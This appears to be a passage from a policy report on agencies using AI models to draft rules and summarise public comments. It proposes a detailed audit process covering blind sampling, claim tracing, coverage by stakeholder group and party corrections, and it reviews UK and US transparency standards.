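The first argument for AI drafting is the shortage of staff. The Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Ascher opposes the department's plan but thinks models could do much of the work of research assistants and junior lawyers, such as reviewing literature, sharpening prose and arguing against a proposal. Supporters also expect models to catch inconsistencies. The National Academy of Public Administration suggests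 that software that tags rules by meaning could help agencies review old rules and find duplication between new ones.

Skerry replies that checking a model's work, including what it left out, would probably take longer than having experts build the record themselves. Skerry gives no measurements, and the claim is clearly wrong for some tasks, since an official can confirm a faulty cross-reference in a minute. Ascher advises against using a model where checking the work would take as much effort as doing it. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but checking that it fits all of them is much harder. Losing experts makes AI drafting more tempting but leaves fewer people who can spot a mistake.

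The critics' deeper objection is that the law gives certain choices to officials. Skerry argues that a model has no basis for deciding how much clean air is worth, or which activities are wrong enough to regulate. Jones and Ünel point out in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies already delegate some work by hiring contractors to read and summarise comments, though AI changes the scale and speed. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's early days, raises the question of whether drafting rules is an "inherently governmental function" that contractors shouldn't perform at all.

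The objection is strong against a plan to turn a topic into a draft rule in 20 minutes, because the model has to choose the limit, the date and the exceptions. If someone checks the draft against the agreement, the objection is weaker for a negotiated rule, because the parties and the agency have already made most of those choices.

The reasons in the preamble are a bigger worry. The furnace committee chose 30 from year five because the furnaces were due for a rebuild and the environmental group got its monitoring in return. A model asked to justify the limit might write that health studies show 30 to be a safe level. That could be true, but it isn't why the committee chose 30. If a later study contradicted it, the rule would be open to attack over a reason nobody had relied on. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to accept the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to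 the census because it appeared to be contrived. A model makes it easier for officials to give an invented reason by accident, because they may never have had a reason of their own to compare with the one it wrote.

Before it asks a model to write a preamble, the agency should therefore write down its reasons, including the evidence it relied on and the alternatives it rejected. Brookings describes a similar process for replying to comments, in which staff outline the replies and a model puts them into the usual format. An official could also ask the model to justify a limit of 45 instead of 30 from the same record. If that preamble is just as convincing, the official should go back to the evidence before signing the one for 30.

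## Auditing the output before it shapes a rule

The official who signs the preamble has probably not read most of the submissions behind it. An audit compares the model's account of those submissions with what people wrote, while the agency can still change the rule. Nobody appears to have published a complete audit for a negotiated rule, so the steps below come from work on consultations and text labelling. Most of these steps should work at least as well with organised parties, because they send fewer documents and have staff who can check how an agency describes them.

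### The steps in order

| Step | Who does it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the tests and pass marks before anyone sees results | The agency and the parties together | Pass marks chosen to suit the result | Errors nobody thought to test for |
| 2. Save the model version, instructions, inputs and answers | Technical staff | Unexplained differences between runs | Whether the answers are right |
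| 3. Trace every claim in the summary to submissions | An official who didn't write the summary | Invented or exaggerated claims | Omissions |
| 4. Label a random sample blind | Two readers who haven't seen the output | Wrong labels and missing common themes | Rare points |
| 5. Run several models and read where they disagree | Policy staff | Comments with more than one plausible reading | Points that every model misses |
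| 6. Measure coverage by stakeholder group | An analyst outside the policy team | One side's arguments dropping out | Groups that never wrote in |
| 7. Run swap tests | Technical staff, with an outsider counting | Slant that depends on names or order | Slant present in every version |
| 8. Let each party correct the account of its own view | The parties | Misread reasons and priorities | Parties with no time to check |
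| 9. Publish the changes | The agency, with an independent auditor | Quiet edits after the audit | Reasons nobody wrote down |

A committee should settle the tests and the pass mark along with its ground rules, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, officials will be tempted to choose a pass mark that the model meets, and the parties will want different tests once they know whom the summary favours. The committee should also reserve some submissions for testing and not use them to adjust the model's instructions. The Department for Transport acknowledges that it may have tuned CAT to its own test questions by evaluating successive versions on them.

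### Saving what the model read

*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does much of the record-keeping. The researchers used it on 4,322 submissions about the European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act, which covers practices such as manipulative web design. The system keeps the output of every stage, and its dashboard shows the model's name and settings and when the run started and finished. An agency should keep the model's answers too, because the same request can produce a different answer next time and the provider may withdraw the model.

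The saved inputs should include the text as the model received it, which may differ from what people sent. In this system, software scanned the PDF attachments, split them into paragraphs and scored each one. Long paragraphs made mostly of letters scored well, and digits lowered the score. The model usually didn't receive paragraphs with low scores. A table of furnace readings is mostly digits, so a filter like this could remove the best evidence a small foundry has.

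Bertaglia and colleagues say that scanning and splitting the text caused the errors that were most serious and hardest to recover from. If the scanner reads straight across a page with two columns, no instruction to the model will repair the text. The system keeps a list of the paragraphs it skipped, so an auditor can read a sample of them.

### Tracing claims in both directions

The system recorded a quotation with every topic. When the researchers searched the submissions for all 20,951 quotations, 99.1 percent matched, leaving about 190 unmatched. A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim attached to it, and the researchers have not yet systematically evaluated the topics themselves, so a person has to read each claim next to its quotation.

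Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, also checked for omissions. The study compared two official summaries from Canada's consultation on its AI strategy with the submissions. The government had sorted the responses with language models and had people review the work at several stages. Mahajan's software took 30 key phrases from each six-sentence summary and more than 2,200 from the submissions on each topic. About 77 percent of the phrases in one summary and 83 percent in the other also appeared in the submissions, but only 13 and 18 percent of the participants' phrases appeared in the summaries.

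Mahajan calls this pattern inconsistent with good-faith compression, which goes too far. Six sentences can't cover 2,200 phrases, so any short summary would do well in one direction and badly in the other. The finding that the summaries effectively excluded 15 to 17 percent of participants is also weaker than it sounds. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their similarity to the nearest summary sentence was more than one standard deviation below average. About 16 percent of people fall below that line in any bell-shaped distribution.

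Looking at who fell below the line is more useful. On the topic of safety and trust, the line excluded 88 percent of a group who distrusted technology and its oversight, and nobody in a group who wrote about building public trust in AI. Someone should still check this result by hand, because the summary did mention strong scepticism. Mahajan acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish a missing view from one that the summary states in general terms. An agency could use scores like these to choose which submissions to reread, but the scores don't prove that a summary is unfair.

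### How many submissions to read

Suppose a share p of the submissions contains a theme. The chance that n random readings all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence of meeting the theme at least once, that chance has to fall to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95 percent chance of finding a theme at least once, a reader needs to read 59 randomly chosen submissions if the theme appears in 5 percent of them, 149 if it appears in 2 percent, and 598 if it appears in 0.5 percent. These figures assume that the reader notices the theme every time. A tired reader who notices it four times out of five needs to read 186 submissions for the same chance of finding the 2 percent theme.

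CAT's developers simulated 200,000 consultations and built a calculator from the results. For 5,000 responses containing 15 themes, each in at least 5 percent of them, the calculator gives a recommended starting sample of 120. By the formula, reading about 111 responses gives a 95 percent chance of seeing all 15 themes if each occurs in exactly 5 percent of responses, independently of the others. The department also tells officials to keep reading if the sample turns up themes that CAT missed.

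The weak point is the 5 percent minimum, and the department says the results are sensitive to it. Someone who read 120 of 5,000 responses would miss a point made by 100 people about 9 percent of the time, and a point made by 25 people more than half the time. Reading more is feasible, since CAT's users averaged 160 minutes per 100 responses, and at that rate 598 would take about 16 hours.

A sample of reasonable size will probably miss an objection that only one expert body raises. Suppose an engineering institute is the only one of 10,000 submitters to report that the approved monitors misread emissions below 30 units. A random sample of 598 has a 6 percent chance of including its submission, and officials would have to read 9,500 submissions to raise that chance to 95 percent. A court might strike down the rule because of the institute's point, so the agency has to read every organised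 submission in full.

Finding those submissions takes some work, since many of the Brazilian comments filed under "individual" came from interest groups, and a retired engineer who writes alone belongs to no group. Officials are safer reading every submission that includes an attachment, data or a technical reference, whoever sent it. In the Digital Fairness consultation, 338 submissions had PDF attachments, few enough for a small team to read.

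### Whether people can check a label in seconds

The random sample must be blind, because people who see the model's label tend to keep it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowd workers, who labelled short excerpts from community discussions. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, and they accepted so many that the distribution of labels changed significantly. The models also scored significantly better when the researchers evaluated them against these assisted labels. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. On the main set of excerpts, people took an average of 54 seconds without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

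Consult's reviewers typically took about 20 seconds per answer, which is enough to fix an obvious mistake but not to measure how much is missing. The crowd workers spent much longer and still deferred to the model, so giving reviewers more time won't solve the problem by itself.

Blind labelling is a better use of reviewers' time than checking every label. At the benefits trial's median of 19 seconds each, checking its 87,738 answers would take about 460 hours. In that time, people could label almost 14,000 answers blind at two minutes each, many times more than an audit needs. An agency that still wants people to check every label can measure how well they do it by planting errors. If staff secretly change 50 correct labels and reviewers catch only 30, the reviewers are probably missing about 40 percent of similar mistakes elsewhere.

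Blind readers also make mistakes. In the DSIT test of Consult, the two policy advisers agreed with each other on themes only 62 percent of the time. Two people should therefore label the sample separately, and a third should settle their differences. The model's labels are useful after that. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' characteristics in several languages, shows people the model's answer only after they have given their own, and an expert then reviews the disagreements. The model's answers included some things people had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

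The Department for Transport lets users skip the formal blind check of CAT's labels because it considers their time better spent on the list of themes. Instead, it gives them a confidence interval for each theme's share. The department calculates this interval by resampling CAT's own labels, so if CAT consistently misapplies a theme, the interval can be narrow but centred on the wrong number. An agency that may have to defend its rule in court should make the blind check compulsory.

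### Disagreements and stakeholder groups

When several models disagree about a comment, officials should read it themselves. Najera and colleagues tested this approach on typed comments and attached documents but left out those with unreadable text. That is fine in an experiment, but an agency has to find a readable copy or ask the sender for one.

Coverage by group depends on how the analyst defines the groups. Thevenard found that private companies commenting to Brazil's telecoms regulator tended to want stricter standards, while trade associations tended to want longer deadlines and less reporting. A single "industry" row would have hidden this difference. In the furnace case, the analyst should keep the manufacturer, the small foundries and the equipment suppliers separate, and use the same groups in the swap tests.

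### Letting each party correct its account

Before the committee sees the summary, the agency should send each party a page listing its positions, the reasons it gave and the quotations behind them. The page should leave out anything the party told a mediator in private. The party then has, say, five working days to reply. Suppose the page lists closing the plant as the environmental group's reason for wanting daily monitoring. The group might reply that it wants monitoring because it distrusts the company's readings. Checking the quotations would not catch this mistake if they mention only the monitoring.

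A party's right to make corrections should cover what it said, not how much weight the agency gives it. If the party and the agency can't agree on a sentence, the party's version should appear beside the agency's. New demands belong in a separate, dated list. Otherwise, a party could use its corrections to harden its position and appear to have held that position all along.

A page that nobody has corrected may still be inaccurate. A foundry owner may not have had time to read it, so an official should phone the smallest parties. A union's head office may also approve a page that the workers at the old plant would dispute.

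Individuals need a simpler way to check whether a summary represented their submission. The software Mahajan released with the Canadian study can produce pages that show participants this. An agency could get much of the benefit by listing the docket numbers under each theme, so that anyone can look up their own comment.

The last step is to publish any corrections to the summary and changes to the rule. One possible format comes from *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), which used GPT-5 to extract the individual obligations in EPA's proposed and final rules and match them to comments. Its released samples identify comments only by their public docket numbers. An agency could publish a similar list with its own reason for each change. If a model does the matching, the matches also need a blind check, since the researchers warn that its labels may be biased.

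### A worked audit

Suppose the furnace rule draws 10,000 submissions. Organisations send 120 of them, including 40 from small foundries. Another 4,000 are copies of a union letter, 30 of which have an added line. The remaining 5,880 are individual comments. The figures in this example are invented and the thresholds are illustrative, so an agency would have to set its own thresholds.

| Work | Assumption | Staff hours |
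|---|---|---|
| Agree the tests and save the run | | 12 |
| Read every organisation's submission | 120 at 45 minutes | 90 |
| Read the lines added to the union letter | 30 at 2 minutes | 1 |
| Trace the claims in the summary | 60 at 10 minutes | 10 |
| Label individual comments blind | 600 at 2 minutes, two readers | 40 |
| Settle the readers' disagreements | 160 at 3 minutes | 8 |
| Read comments on which models disagree | 400 at 3 minutes | 20 |
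| Compare coverage by group | | 6 |
| Run swap tests | | 8 |
| Deal with the parties' corrections | 12 parties at 1 hour | 12 |
| Publish the changes | | 10 |
| Test a repair on fresh comments | 200 at 2 minutes, two readers | 13 |
| Total | | 230 |

One person would need about 287 hours to read everything once, apart from the identical letters. The model therefore saves only a fifth of the time, before counting setup. With ten times as many individual comments, a full reading would take over 2,000 hours, but the audit would take about 410, because the blind sample stays the same size and only the number of disagreements to read grows. On these assumptions, an agency with a few thousand submissions should read them without the model.

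The agency decides what to do by comparing the results with thresholds it fixed in advance:

| Check | Accept | Repair and rerun | Abandon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the summary that their quotations don't support | Up to 5% | 5–15% | Over 15% | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Blind readers' labels that the model missed | Up to 15% | 15–30% | Over 30% | 169 of 1,300 (13%) |
| New themes in the blind sample | None | 1 to 3 | 4 or more | 1 |
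| Gap between the best- and worst-covered groups | Up to 5 points | 5–20 points | Over 20 points | 17 points |
| Swap test, difference in 20 drafts per order | Up to 5 | 6 or more | Still 6 or more after a repair | 11 against 9 |

The 15 percent limit on missed labels is demanding but realistic. CAT missed about 10 percent of the labels people had assigned across its blind test. On one question from a real consultation, it missed 21 percent, so it would have needed repair under this limit.

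In the example, two results call for a repair. The first is a new theme, fumes on the night shift, which appears in four of the 600 sampled comments, suggesting between 10 and 100 in the whole docket. The second is a gap between groups, which shows up in the full reading of the organisations' submissions. The model found 97 percent of the points made by large companies and trade associations, 96 percent of those made by unions and community groups, and 80 percent of those made by small foundries. The overall score of 94 percent would have hidden this gap. Staff check the paragraphs the model skipped and find that they include the foundries' tables of test readings.

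The staff put the tables back, add the night-shift theme and run the model again. Coverage of the foundries rises to 95 percent, and the model misses 12 percent of the labels in a fresh blind sample of 200. They need a fresh sample because they have already used the first one to improve the system. But this sample is too small to search again for rare themes, since it would miss a 0.5 percent theme more than a third of the time.

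The agency accepts the output, corrects the three unsupported claims and adds by hand all the points organisations made that the model still missed. Known objections should be included however well the output scores. If the repair had failed, officials would have read the remaining comments themselves and used the model only to search them.

### Official standards

Britain has the most developed system of public records for government AI, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. According to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, the government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish records. The government only encourages other public bodies to publish them, and it exempts information that could damage commercial interests or help people game a system. In May 2025, Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic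 Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* reported 36 records published over the previous few months, 26 of them from central departments and their agencies. A government index page, *Document type*, lists 155 records.

Consult's record under the standard describes each stage of the tool, links to open-source code and includes the results of the test against policy advisers. But under "model version" it gives the version of the software interface, dated February 2024, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. That is not enough to repeat a run. According to the record, there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions, and each department handles complaints about responses. Because the record describes the tool only in general, it can't show a foundry owner what Consult did with a particular submission.

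In the United States, OMB, the White House budget office, requires agencies to follow minimum practices for managing the risks of "high-impact" AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this approach through memos from the Biden and Trump administrations. According to the National Law Review, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its impact, ensure human oversight and offer remedies or appeals to the people affected.

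An agency could argue that a summary of comments falls outside this definition because officials make the decision. That is reasonable if the officials have read the organised submissions and checked a blind sample. If they have read only the summary, the model's output largely determines which safety objections they consider, and the agency should treat it as high-impact. Even then, general testing before use wouldn't show what the model left out of a particular docket.

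*Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck's August 2026 essay for Reboot Democracy, proposes standards that fit this work better. AI-assisted listening should be faithful to what people said, preserve plurality and disagreement, let readers trace claims to the evidence, and let the people represented contest the result. These are goals, so an agency still needs a measurement and a pass mark for each. Fidelity and traceability are the easiest to test, but a summary can meet both and still omit the small foundries. Checking plurality therefore requires the blind sample and the comparison between groups, and contestability requires a deadline and someone with the authority to change the text.

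Noveck also asks for a clear connection between what a government hears and what it decides. For the furnace rule, the agency would have to show the engineering institute which clause changed because of its warning about the monitors, or explain why none did.
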